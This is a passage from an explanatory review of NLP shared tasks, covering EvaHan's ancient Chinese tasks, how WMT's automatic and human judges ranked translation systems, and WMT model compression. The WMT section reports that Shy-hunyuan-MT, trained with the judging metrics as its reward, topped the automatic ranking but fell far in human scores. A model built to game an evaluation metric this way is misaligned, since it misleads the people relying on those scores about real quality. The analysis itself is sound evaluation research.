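The choice of W2NER probably mattered more. In the team's preliminary comparison of four designs with the same encoder, W2NER averaged 88.48 and a BiLSTM with a CRF averaged 86.33. Xia warns that these scores may be too high because overlapping passages could be in both the training and evaluation portions. Any overlap affected all four designs, so their ranking is more believable than their scores.

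Wuhan's team used a method that takes less compute, masking impossible label sequences such as the middle of a name directly after a one-character name. *Logits-Constrained Framework with RoBERTa for Ancient Chinese NER* reports that this worked better than a CRF when there were many labels, and that adding a BiLSTM made results worse. The winning system contained a BiLSTM, so its value seems to depend on the rest of the design.

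In 2024 the permitted model was a large language model, and teams could choose whether to train it. In *Ancient Chinese Punctuation via In-Context Learning*, Huang left the model unchanged and put worked examples in the prompt. In *Sentence Segmentation and Sentence Punctuation based on XunziALLM*, Chen (2024) trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

LoRA became the usual method in 2026, when closed-track teams had to adapt a seven-billion-parameter model with a few thousand examples per task. LoRA builds an adapter that adds a correction to each large weight matrix W. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the adapted matrix is W + BA. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix contains 16 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 128,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Meng used rank 16, and Shu and Zhou used rank 64.

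With the model and often the training method in common, much of the 2026 teams' effort went into the data, the prompts and the handling of output:

- Li and colleagues (entrants, unlike the authors of the overview papers) altered the training images in 17 ways and imitated handwriting styles. Their error rate was 27.5% below the baseline's on printed pages and 4.5% below it on handwritten ones.
- Xia, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote separate prompts for transcribing text and for predicting the coordinates of page elements.
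- Liang and Liu gave the model whole columns of text at full resolution.
- Yin and Zhao (2026) cleaned up the output with linguistic rules. In the open track they also tried a second, general-purpose model as a corrector.

The call for participation allowed only the training data and one pretrained model. It is debatable whether the first team's hand correction of the layout annotations counts as an outside resource.

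Outsiders also have trouble checking whether an entry obeyed the closed rules. Koichi Yasuoka (安岡孝一) reported on the Japanese site Srad that he ran a toolkit called esupar on the 2022 data and scored the output with the organisers' program. In about 15 minutes he had a tagging F1 of 91.68 on Test A, which would have placed second in the closed track. But he doubted that anyone would believe the result was "closed", because the toolkit's training module is a black box with fine adjustments for another annotation scheme. Although his experiment was informal and he already had the answers, it suggests that an ordinary tagger could achieve almost all of the closed winner's 14-point lead over the dictionary baseline.

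### Why closed scores beat open scores

In two of three editions, the best closed score on Test A was higher than the best open score.

| Test A | Closed teams | Best closed F1 | Open teams | Best open F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, tagging | 14 | 92.05 | 5 | 92.56 |
| 2024, punctuation | 6 | 75.29 | 1 | 72.12 |
| 2025, names | 10 | 85.04 | 6 | 84.11 |

The open rules allow everything that the closed rules allow, so any team could have submitted its closed system to the open track and scored the same. But the LT4HALA organisers required only a closed run from 2024 entrants and made the open run optional. The best of six closed-track teams will usually beat the only open-track team, whatever the two tracks permit, so the result doesn't show that extra resources hurt.

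Comparing each team with itself removes this problem. Nine teams have scores in both tracks on Test A:

| Team | Closed F1 | Open F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Fudan | 92.05 | 92.56 | +0.51 |
| 2022, Harbin | 85.74 | 86.47 | +0.73 |
| 2022, Beijing Language and Culture | 85.23 | 84.23 | −1.00 |
| 2022, Zhongbei College, Nanjing | 88.16 | 87.71 | −0.45 |
| 2022, Nanjing Posts and Telecommunications | 61.39 | 60.20 | −1.19 |
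| 2024, China Telecom | 71.30 | 72.12 | +0.82 |
| 2025, Nanjing | 83.02 | 84.11 | +1.09 |
| 2025, Toronto | 81.18 | 81.25 | +0.07 |
| 2025, Renmin and Midu | 85.04 | 78.25 | −6.79 |

China Telecom, the only team to enter the open track in 2024, scored higher there than in the closed track. The best open score was still three points below the best closed score because Midu, the closed winner, didn't enter the open track. In 2025 Nanjing University had the best open score, and it too scored higher in the open track than in the closed one.

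Five teams did better with their open entries than with their closed ones and four did worse, but the differences were small except for Renmin's. Renmin's open entry found slightly more of the true names than its closed entry but marked many more false ones, and precision fell from 88.97 to 73.14. The open entry looks like a different kind of system rather than the same one with more data. Li and colleagues note in the 2025 overview that some teams prompted large language models but gained little.

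Being allowed to use other resources therefore helped most teams little on Test A. Results on the other test sets are also mixed. China Telecom's open entry scored 3.67 points lower than its closed one on the *Zuozhuan*, while Nanjing's 2025 open entry beat its closed one on all three sets. In 2022 Zhongbei College won the open track on Test B with 89.47, more than it scored on Test A, although almost every other team did worse on the new books. Li and colleagues suggest that outside resources may explain this, but the college submitted no closed run on Test B for comparison.

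### The 2024 reversal

In the 2024 closed track, the order of the top four teams on Test A, the unpublished texts, was exactly reversed on Test B, the *Zuozhuan*:

| Team | Test A F1 | Rank | Test B F1 | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midu | 75.29 | 1 | 80.01 | 4 | 9 |
| Soochow | 72.67 | 2 | 80.89 | 3 | 1 |
| China Telecom | 71.30 | 3 | 82.40 | 2 | 1 |
| Nanjing, team 2 | 70.12 | 4 | 82.43 | 1 | 9 |
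| Nanjing, team 1 | 66.41 | 5 | 77.98 | 5 | 0 |
| Beijing Normal | 64.28 | 6 | 76.26 | 6 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if it is exactly reversed and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of teams and d is the difference between a team's two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 20) / (6 × 35) = 0.43. About one in five random shufflings of six teams would agree at least this well. All of the agreement comes from the two lowest teams, since ρ for the top four alone is −1.

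The margins on Test B were small. Nanjing's second team beat China Telecom by 0.03 points, which is effectively a tie, and 2.42 points separated first from fourth. But Midu's lead of more than five points over Nanjing's second team on Test A is harder to dismiss. The scores by genre show where it came from:

| Test A genre | Share of punctuation marks | Midu | Soochow | China Telecom | Nanjing, team 2 |
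|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County annals | 44% | 73.21 | 72.13 | 73.91 | 74.10 |
| Lists of local products | 20% | 81.63 | 81.85 | 82.20 | 63.73 |
| Buddhist sutras | 20% | 71.80 | 61.91 | 50.47 | 62.53 |
| Academy records | 15% | 77.43 | 75.46 | 75.60 | 75.25 |

Nanjing's second team was the best of the six on county annals but fell about 18 points behind the other three on product lists, which are strings of names, of birds for example, with a mark after each one. Judging by its precision and recall, the team's system inserted only 82% as many marks as the human editors on Test A, but 94% as many on the *Zuozhuan*. Midu's system was steadier, at 91% and 93%.

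Midu won because it did much better than China Telecom on the sutras, Buddhist texts of which the training data contained very few. Without the sutras, both score about 76 when the other genres are weighted by their number of marks. Handling sutras well is a real strength, but a test set with fewer of them might have produced another winner. The *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle, contains neither sutras nor product lists, so it hardly tested this strength and didn't expose Nanjing's main weakness.

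### Punctuation or segmentation

The ranking also depended on which score the organisers used. They calculated separate F1 scores for sentence segmentation and punctuation, and ranked teams by punctuation. China Telecom had the best segmentation F1 on Test A, 88.86 against Midu's 88.47, but placed third. On the sutras, it found most of the breaks but often chose the wrong mark, with an F1 of 83.44 for segmentation and only 50.47 for punctuation.

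China Telecom also led in segmentation on Test B. If teams had been ranked by segmentation, it would have won on both test sets, and the two rankings would have agreed much better (ρ = 0.83). A historian who only wants to know where the sentences end would have good reason to prefer China Telecom's system, while a publisher preparing an edition needs the correct marks and would probably choose Midu's.

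The punctuation score depends little on the rarer marks, because commas and full stops made up three-quarters of all the marks in Test A. Midu's winning system found 79% of the commas but only 14 of the 139 opening quotation marks. Had it also handled direct speech perfectly, its score would have risen by only about two points.

In 2026 the organisers replaced the single deciding measure with a combined score. Li's *EvaHan2026 Ancient Chinese OCR Shared Tasks* announced the change and listed precision, recall, F1, BLEU, three versions of ROUGE (which, like BLEU, measures shared wording) and two measures of layout. Several of these reward correct characters in the correct order, so transcription counted for more than layout unless the organisers weighted the measures to compensate.

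Rankings were more stable in the other years. In 2022, twelve teams had closed runs on both test sets, and ρ between their tagging ranks was 0.94. In 2025, with ten teams, ρ was 0.65 between the two sets of histories and 0.71 between Test A and the medical books. Renmin and Midu came first on all three test sets. One team from Northeast Forestry University placed second on Test A and eighth on Test B, but only 1.39 points separated second place from eighth on Test B.

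### Familiar texts and new books

Every 2024 team scored higher on the *Zuozhuan* than on the unpublished texts, by margins ranging from 4.7 points for Midu to 12.3 for Nanjing's second team. Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, because the *Zuozhuan* was in XunziALLM's pretraining data. Li and colleagues report in the 2024 overview that part of it was also in the official training set with its punctuation, so the systems had been trained on some of the answers. The organisers knew this and labelled the Test B results "for comparison only".

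It is unclear how much of the rise was due to memorization, because the two test sets also differ in genre and style. Test A includes sutras, which every team but Midu found hard. Separating these causes would require unpublished text in the style of the *Zuozhuan*, but very little text from that period is unpublished.

In 2022, by contrast, SikuRoBERTa's pretraining data included the characters of the *Zuozhuan* but not the word boundaries and tags that the teams had to supply. The same is true of the two histories in Test B, since both are in the *Siku Quanshu*. Test B was blind only in that nobody had published its annotation.

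LT4HALA explained that Test A would show how a system performs on the book it was trained on, and Test B how it performs on similar content from other books. Fudan's closed-track score fell by 4.3 points from Test A to Test B, and Harbin's fell by 16.1. Li and colleagues blame words that were missing from the training data. Harbin was about six points behind Fudan on Test A but 18 points behind on Test B, so Test A alone would have understated the gap between them on new books.

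The 2025 test sets all came from the same sources as the training data, with 80% of each collection used for training and 20% for testing. The organisers asked how an evaluation can be fair when so many pretraining corpora contain historical texts, and their closest answer was Test C, which was drawn from medical books. They report that scores on Test C were about six points lower than on Test B. But Test A is a better comparison, because it had six types of name to find, as Test C did, while Test B had only three. Renmin scored only half a point lower on Test C than on Test A, seven other teams scored between 1.4 and 2.6 points lower, and Toronto scored 2.1 points higher. Much of the six-point gap therefore probably comes from the number of name types rather than the change of subject.

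Contamination is also possible in the 2026 handwriting test. LT4HALA lists two existing datasets of the Buddhist canon, TKH and MTH, among the test's sources. Anyone training a general vision model could have included them, and the entrants had no practical way to check whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on them.

### Repairing the output

In 2024, language models also introduced copying errors. A punctuation system should add marks without changing the text, but a model that generates text can drop, add or replace characters. Li and colleagues found that most submissions differed from the original in 1% to 2% of characters, and the worst in 8%. On Test A, 1% is about 500 characters.

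The scoring program aligns each output with the correct text, so altered characters can disrupt the comparison. The organisers repaired 27 of the 32 submissions before scoring them. The overview marks every team's Test A files as altered, but only three teams' files for the *Zuozhuan*. Perhaps the models copied the *Zuozhuan* more faithfully because it was in their training data.

Without the repair, a team could have lost points for correctly placed punctuation because of a single missing character. But the repair also meant that the published F1 scores don't penalise changed words, which are a more serious problem for an editor of a historical source than misplaced commas. The organisers didn't publish scores for the unrepaired files, so nobody can tell whether the repair changed the ranking.

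The problem continued in 2025, when the organisers again corrected many files automatically. Their overview gives the same figures as the year before, 1% to 2% and at most 8%, in nearly the same words, so these may not be new measurements. The closed track should have been less affected because its only permitted model was an encoder, which labels the characters it receives and cannot rewrite them. The organisers recommend that teams using generative models either restrict which characters the model can produce or compare the output with the original.

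### Error rates from different test sets

In the 2026 results, Meng's EvaHan system had an error rate of about 3% on printed pages. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Chinese Ancient Documents* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models on AncientDoc, a collection of about 3,000 pages from roughly 100 old books. The lowest character error rate on the project's page, *AncientDoc*, is 32.03%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Because the two figures come from different test sets, they don't establish that a small adapted model makes a tenth as many mistakes as a much larger general one.

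The one model that appears in both evaluations shows why this doesn't follow. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an error rate of 35.47% on AncientDoc, but the EvaHan baseline built on it had about 6.2% on printed pages. Training could explain some of the difference, if the organisers adapted their baseline to the task. The rest must come from the pages and the scoring. If they didn't adapt it, the AncientDoc test was nearly six times as hard by this measure, and Gemini's 32% might correspond to a single-digit error rate on EvaHan's pages.

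Several differences between the two tests could produce such a gap. AncientDoc requires a model to transcribe a whole page in the right order, including small notes between the columns, and Yu and colleagues deliberately included pages with blurred ink or damage. A model that recognizes every character correctly but transcribes the columns in the wrong order will have a high error rate. Extra characters also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%. For example, a model that outputs twelve wrong characters for a ten-character text has an error rate of 120%. The small model InternVL2.5-2B reached 120.72%.

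Scores also depend on how variant characters are treated, since many Chinese characters have more than one written form. Wang and colleagues report EvaHan's best accuracy on printed pages as 97.36% after allowing for variants. Stricter scoring would count some of the same transcriptions as wrong.

F1 scores are no easier to compare. On AncientDoc, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a character F1 of only 12.85, although its error rate implies it transcribed most characters correctly. Yu and colleagues must be counting matches much more strictly than EvaHan does, perhaps by exact position on the page. The choice of measure affects comparisons even within AncientDoc. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B has an error rate of 35.40%, almost the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, but a much higher F1 of 20.20.

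The AncientDoc reference texts may also favour Qwen models. Yu and colleagues had a larger Qwen2.5-VL model draft each transcription, and human annotators corrected it. Any mistakes the annotators missed would favour models that make the same mistakes, much as Baidu's wording may have helped Baidu in EvaHan 2023. Testing whether an adapted small model reads old books better than Gemini would require running both on the same pages and scoring them with the same program.

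## Machine translation at WMT: model-size limits and the choice of judge

Most EvaHan tasks have one official answer, but a sentence can have many good translations, so a translation contest also needs a judge. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, has compared translation systems every year since 2006. Its general task, which began as a news translation task, uses both automatic metrics and human annotators. In 2025, the metric scores and human judgments differed sharply for some entries.

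*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports on 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers collected the other 24: 20 large language models, three online translation services and one older translation model. The task covered about 30 language pairs, and people judged the output for 16 of them. Most of the source texts were recent news articles, social media posts, transcripts of online videos and fiction, because recent texts are less likely to be in a model's training data.

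### A limit on size

The rules that WMT (2025) published divided entries into two tracks. Teams in the constrained track had to meet three conditions:

- They could use any training data and any models that were publicly available under a licence allowing non-commercial use.
- The final model could have at most 20 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns during training.
- They had to release those parameters, also known as weights, so that others could run the model.

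The unconstrained track had no such limits. Constrained systems competed only with one another, while unconstrained systems competed with everyone. The constrained track was much looser than EvaHan's closed track, which prescribed one model and one training set. Constrained teams could use a larger model during development, for example by training a small model on its translations.

The limit restricted model size but not computation, so a team could run a 14-billion-parameter model once per paragraph or several hundred times and still qualify. WMT (2026) closed two other gaps the following year. It now adds up the parameters of all the models a team combines, and it counts a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network at a time, at its full size. The second rule matters for models such as Tencent's Hy-MT3-30B-A3B, presented in *Hy-MT3* (2026). This model has 30 billion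 parameters but activates only three billion at a time, so it is over the limit at its full size but would be far under it if only active parameters counted.

Budgets also varied among the systems the organisers ran. They gave every language model the same kind of plain instruction, with no examples. However, they let Gemini 2.5 Pro reason at length before answering and switched reasoning off for Qwen3-235B. Translating the main test set cost about $251 with Gemini, $32 with GPT-4.1 and $2.50 with Qwen.

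### Choosing among candidate translations

One way to spend extra computation is to generate many translations of a passage and submit the best one. Quality estimation (QE) re-ranking does this with a metric that scores a translation by looking only at it and the source text. Suppose a model produces four candidates, and we somehow know what careful readers would think of each:

| Candidate | Readers' score | Metric's error | QE score |
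|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −1 | 79 |
| B | 82 | +4 | 86 |
| C | 78 | +2 | 80 |
| D | 80 | −5 | 75 |

Both sets of scores average 80. Re-ranking picks B, which is 6 points above average on the metric but only 2 points above average with readers. The other 4 points are the metric's error in B's favour. Choosing the highest score favours translations that the metric overrates as well as translations that are good. If the contest uses the same metric, or a related one that makes the same mistakes, the system gets credit for all 6 points.

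Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead picks the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the others. If C is the set of candidates and u(y, y′) is a metric of how well y matches y′, the chosen translation is

ŷ = argmax over y in C of [1 / (|C| − 1)] × Σ u(y, y′),

where the sum runs over every candidate y′ other than y. The idea is that nobody has the correct translation yet, so the other candidates stand in for it. "Risk" is the expected loss from choosing a translation that differs from the correct one, and maximising the expected match minimises it.

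Suppose the source says a bridge will reopen on 15 May, and the model gets the date wrong in two of three attempts. The official reference is "The bridge will reopen on 15 May", and u is the F1 score for shared words.

| Candidate | Average match with the other two | Match with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| On 15 May the bridge is open again | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| The bridge will reopen on 5 May | 0.70 | 0.86 |
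| The bridge will open on 5 May | 0.76 | 0.71 |

MBR decoding picks the third candidate. Submitting it instead of the first raises the automatic score from 0.67 to 0.71 but gives readers the wrong date. Teams normally use neural metrics, which can recognise paraphrases, but the same problem arises whenever the metric penalises an error too lightly. The method also requires a lot of computation, since 100 candidates need up to 9,900 comparisons for each passage.

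In 2025, eleven teams reported using MBR decoding and nine mentioned quality estimation. These methods can produce real improvements. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system that used both, came first in English→Chinese in the human evaluation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that selecting a translation by comparing candidates with one another in a round-robin vote agrees with human judgements much better than the more standard methods do.

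### The automatic judge and the human judges

In August 2025 the organisers released a provisional ranking and warned that it might favour systems that used re-ranking or MBR decoding (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). For most languages, their AutoRank combined five scores. Two came from language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, judging with the GEMBA-ESA prompt. The other three came from MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi, which are metrics trained to predict human scores. For each of the five, the organisers subtracted the median system's score and divided by the difference between the best score and the 25th percentile. They then averaged the results and rescaled them so that the best of N systems got 1 and the worst got N, which means that an AutoRank of 1.0 doesn't show how far the best system led.

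For the final ranking, most annotators used error span annotation (ESA). An annotator reads the source and the translation, highlights each error, labels it minor or major, and then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make scores more consistent than giving a score alone. In Japanese→Chinese and English→Korean, annotators also classified each error, and a formula calculated the score from the errors.

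The organisers sorted the systems by average score and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems passage by passage, to find which differences were statistically significant. A system's rank range extends in each direction until it reaches a system that differs significantly from it. A cluster ends only where no system's range crosses the boundary. In English→Japanese, Gemini's range of 2–4 does not overlap GPT-4.1's range of 5–6, but Algharb's range of 2–6 overlaps both, so all three belong to the same cluster.

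The final ranking sometimes differed greatly from the automatic one. The final ranks below include a professional human translation, which came first in Arabic and Japanese.

| Language pair | System | Automatic position | Final rank | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English→Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 |
| | Wenyiil | 2 | 15–18 | 1.4 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 10 | 2 | 77.0 |
| | Command A | 15 | 3 | 74.0 |
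| English→Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 |
| | In2x | 2 | 9–16 | 77.8 |
| | Mistral-Medium | 10 | 2–5 | 84.8 |
| English→Czech | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 2 | 87.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 1 | 88.7 |

Among the systems that people judged, Spearman's ρ between the automatic and human rankings was 0.80 for Czech, 0.63 for Japanese and −0.27 for Egyptian Arabic. The Arabic systems that placed higher in the automatic ranking tended to place somewhat lower in the human one.

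Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this was because its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with XCOMET and GEMBA scores as the reward. The developers used a larger version of XCOMET than the organisers did and a different language model for GEMBA, but the two sets of judges were evidently similar enough for the training to help. Training on a metric works much like re-ranking translations with it, except that the model learns to produce what the metric overrates. The team did not report using re-ranking or MBR decoding. In2x, which also fell a long way in Japanese, used MBR decoding.

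The organisers had partly encouraged this. Their rules recommended COMET, from the same family as XCOMET and CometKiwi, for testing systems during development.

The Arabic result has another cause. The task was to translate into Egyptian Arabic, but many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and annotators gave those translations scores near zero. CometKiwi's input doesn't include the target language, and it scored GPT-4.1's output below that of 22 other systems. GPT-4.1 as a judge, with a prompt that named the target language, did much better. Its five highest-scoring systems were the five that annotators preferred, though in a different order. (One of the five was GPT-4.1 itself, but the annotators also put it first among the machines.) An automatic judge could therefore have identified the best Arabic systems, but averaging its scores with those of the three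 trained metrics hid most of that information.

The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would judge. They could afford human evaluation of about 18 systems per language pair, so they took the eight best constrained systems and filled the remaining places in AutoRank order. For Egyptian Arabic, IRB-MT was 22nd in the automatic order but got one of the places reserved for constrained systems and finished seventh, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT. Llama-4-Maverick was 23rd and unconstrained, so no annotator saw its translations, although GPT-4.1 had scored them slightly above IRB-MT's. Its official rank remained somewhere below 19th.

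For Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, the organisers did not trust the neural metrics and used chrF++, which counts the character sequences and words a translation shares with a reference translation. IRB-MT scored 28.9 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 28.8 on chrF++, but annotators gave IRB-MT 59.6 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 1.7.

### How far to trust the annotators

Human scores are the better evidence here, but their quality varied by language. Kocmi and colleagues list 40 annotators for English→Japanese and only one for English→Czech, so they could not calculate agreement for Czech. On passages that all annotators scored, the correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but 0.23 for Chinese. The two Ukrainian annotators averaged 23 seconds per passage, or 0.3 seconds per source word, which is barely enough time to read both texts, let alone compare them.

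For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience reviewed the official annotations and found nonexistent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. Some annotators had marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic, yet their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents in nine translations. Gemini, the official winner, still ranked first, but Claude and one online service looked overrated.

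Human evaluation protocols can also divide the same systems differently. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that WMT's own ESA scores separated eight systems into two clusters, one containing seven of them. A new round of ESA produced six clusters, and the paper's proposed protocol produced seven. More clusters make a ranking more decisive but don't prove that its order is right, and the paper's rankings were inconsistent across protocols and measures.

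Some of the organisers also had a stake in the results. Tom Kocmi, who leads the task, works at Cohere, which makes Command A. In 2025, Cohere's staff judged the English→Italian translations, including those from three of the company's own models. None of the three reached the first cluster in Italian. Command A was also one of the two language models in AutoRank. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) discloses the conflict in its description of Cohere's 2026 entry.

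That entry also shows how hard it is to keep automatic judges out of a system. Cohere submitted it without MBR decoding or other search methods, to show what the model could do unaided, but had used automatic judges to select training examples and as a reward in reinforcement learning. Cohere reports that reinforcement learning made translation worse in a few languages with little training data, because the judge was weak in those languages, and that it added another training step to correct this.

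### Small models against large ones

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most successful system in 2025, placing in the first cluster for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. The organisers name Shy-hunyuan-MT as the best constrained system. It was in its category's winning cluster for ten pairs, so it was still very good for its size, even though the automatic judge overrated it.

Systems small enough for the constrained track reached the overall first cluster in five language pairs. Algharb won English→Chinese outright, where Gemini ranked 6–11. Algharb and Wenyiil tied with Gemini for first in English→Ukrainian, and Shy-hunyuan-MT shared first place in English→Italian, English→Korean and Czech→Ukrainian. The gap between Gemini and the constrained systems was much wider in languages with less training data. In English→Icelandic, Gemini scored 77.6 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 63.2, while the human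 translation scored 87.5.

These results are evidence that specialised small models can match far larger general ones in widely used languages. They don't measure the effect of size, because the systems also differed in training and in how they ran. The teams behind the small entries had spent months adapting them to translation. The organisers ran most of the large models unmodified, with one generic prompt, which they acknowledge may have handicapped models that expect a specific translation instruction. Gemini, however, had the benefit of compute-intensive reasoning. WMT's separate compression task compares systems under tighter conditions.

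### Test sets that had become too easy

The findings paper's subtitle is "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". When nearly every system translates a text well, differences in score are small and mostly reflect noise or the annotators' taste, so the text does little to show which system is better. Cohere's developers had the same problem when training their 2026 entry, because after the first training stage the model translated over 90% of the training documents without a major error.

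The organisers responded by selecting harder texts. They used a model to predict, from the source text alone, how well systems would translate each document. They kept the documents with the lowest predicted translation quality and removed garbled ones by hand. For English news, they collected only opinion pieces, which are usually written in a more complex style than plain reports. They then gave annotators the half of the finished test set on which the systems' translations differed most.

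The fiction served as a partial control for the selection of hard texts, because there were too few stories to pick only the hard ones. The best English→Japanese system scored 98.4 on fiction, 92.1 on social media, 88.9 on news and 86.3 on speech. Other languages mostly followed the same pattern, which suggests that the selection did find harder texts. The comparison is imperfect because the speech texts contained transcription errors, and annotators looking for errors may give full marks to a story that is accurate but dull.

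A system that scores 80 on passages chosen for their difficulty would probably score higher on ordinary ones, and the systems could rank differently there. Difficult passages suit a contest meant to separate strong systems, but the results are less useful for choosing software to translate routine emails.

Even on these texts, only six of the 15 language pairs with a human translation had it in the first cluster. Kocmi and colleagues caution that professional translations for WMT aren't edited the way a published book is, and that annotators' preferences may have affected the results.

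### The changes in 2026

The 2026 rules dealt with several of these problems. People would judge every team's main entry, except obviously broken ones and possibly the weakest unconstrained systems if too many teams entered. The organisers also stopped publishing preliminary automatic results. Cases like Llama-4-Maverick's, in which a promising system misses human evaluation because of its metric score, should therefore be much rarer.

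To make this possible, WMT planned to use "dynamic sampling", which directs more of the annotators' time to the leading systems as scores come in. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, analyse several ways to do it. One is to choose each system with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With 20 systems, the leader would get about 28% of the annotations instead of an equal share of 5%, and the last system would get 1.4%. This separates the top systems more reliably but leaves the order at the bottom less certain. WMT's rules don't specify a formula.

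The second change was a contrastive protocol, in which annotators see several translations of the same text side by side and score each one. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested it on English→Japanese translations from the 2025 contest. Showing three translations at once reduced the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average instead of 20. A translation scored very slightly lower when it appeared next to a better one.

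Whether machines outranked professional translators into Japanese also depended on who judged them and how. The human translation came first in the official 2025 ranking, with 89.2 points to Gemini's 85.8. In their experiment, it came fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time, and third, behind Gemini and Algharb, when they saw three. The experiment used new annotators, new instructions and a smaller set of texts without fiction, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

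The third change was that the organisers would collect mainly open-weight language models and fewer proprietary ones, except in a few language pairs where they planned a wider comparison. Outsiders can download and rerun open-weight models, so their results are easier to check. But first place in most pairs no longer implies a win over the strongest commercial systems.

The task also grew. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that texts could now come with instructions on, for example, formality or terminology, and that ignoring them would count as a translation error. A 2026 score therefore partly measures how well a system follows instructions.

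The conference took place in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the findings paper, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", as the first talk in the programme.

*Hy-MT3* reports results from the same conference's contest for automatic judges. Each judge's score averages two correlations with human judgements, one for individual passages and one for whole systems. The best language-model judges scored about 0.83. The character-matching metric chrF scored 0.746, ahead of XCOMET at 0.681 and an older CometKiwi at 0.575. AutoRank had included metrics from both of these neural families the year before.

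Even good language-model judges disagree about close competitors. Tencent's team used two of them to score translations of most of the 2026 test set. The team's own method, which uses models from DeepSeek and Qwen, gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 87.1 and Tencent's much smaller Hy-MT3-30B-A3B 85.6. GEMBA, run with an open model from OpenAI, put Tencent's model ahead by 81.1 to 79.2.

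## Model compression at WMT: one fixed model on one fixed machine

WMT's model compression task compares how fast translation systems run and how much memory they need. Entrants shrink a general-purpose language model while trying to preserve its translation quality, and the organisers run every finished system on the same machine. In WMT's general task, teams run their own systems and submit only the translations, so the results don't show speed or memory use. The compression task began in 2025 and revived a series on efficient translation that had run from 2018 to 2022.

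All teams in the constrained track start from the same model. In the first year this was Aya Expanse 8B, and three teams entered (Gaido, Gowda and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task on Model Compression*). The organisers ran the entries on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. In 2026 the organisers switched to Google's Gemma 3 12B and a newer GPU, the H100, and 13 teams took part (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*). Teams in the 2026 unconstrained track could compress any model with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

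Each 2026 entry contained the model, the code and an installation script. The organisers tried it on a small input, excluded any output with the wrong number of lines, and timed it at several batch sizes (the number of passages translated at once).

### How entrants shrink a model

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Gemma 3 12B normally uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so its 12 billion parameters take up 24 GB. At 8 bits they take up 12 GB, and at 4 bits they take up 6 GB.

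Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into blocks and gives each block its own scale. Suppose a block contains 0.12, −0.52, 0.33 and 0.70. With a scale of 0.1, the software stores the integers 1, −5, 3 and 7, and the model calculates with 0.1, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. If the last parameter were 7.0 instead, the scale would have to be about 1, and 0.12 and 0.33 would become 0. Methods such as GPTQ use sample texts to choose integers whose rounding errors partly cancel out.

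In *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank*, Gowda (2026) measured what this saves. He is one of the task's organisers and also entered it for Microsoft, under the name TahomaMT.

| Bits per parameter | Calculated size | File | GPU memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 GB | 23.5 GB | 23.2 GB | 4,486 |
| 8 | 12 GB | 11.8 GB | 14.4 GB | 4,891 |
| 4 | 6 GB | 6.7 GB | 9.7 GB | 5,103 |

The 4-bit file is larger than 6 GB partly because it contains the scales and keeps some parameters at 8 bits. Speed rises by only 14% because the GPU still converts the parameters back to 16 bits before multiplying. Gowda's fastest version also used 8-bit numbers for the multiplication and reached 6,094 tokens per second.

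Pruning removes parts of the model. Some parts are useless for this task, such as Gemma's image encoder (0.84 GB) and the quarter of its vocabulary that belongs to scripts other than Latin, Arabic and Chinese. Several teams also removed parts that translation does use, namely whole layers or many of the units inside them, and then retrained the model to recover the lost quality. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the output of a larger one. Low-rank factorisation replaces a large matrix with a product of two thin ones, like those in a LoRA adapter.

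Software can make a model run faster without changing it. For instance, the widely used program vLLM starts on a new passage as soon as it finishes any passage in the batch, so the GPU is rarely idle.

### 2025: a strong free baseline

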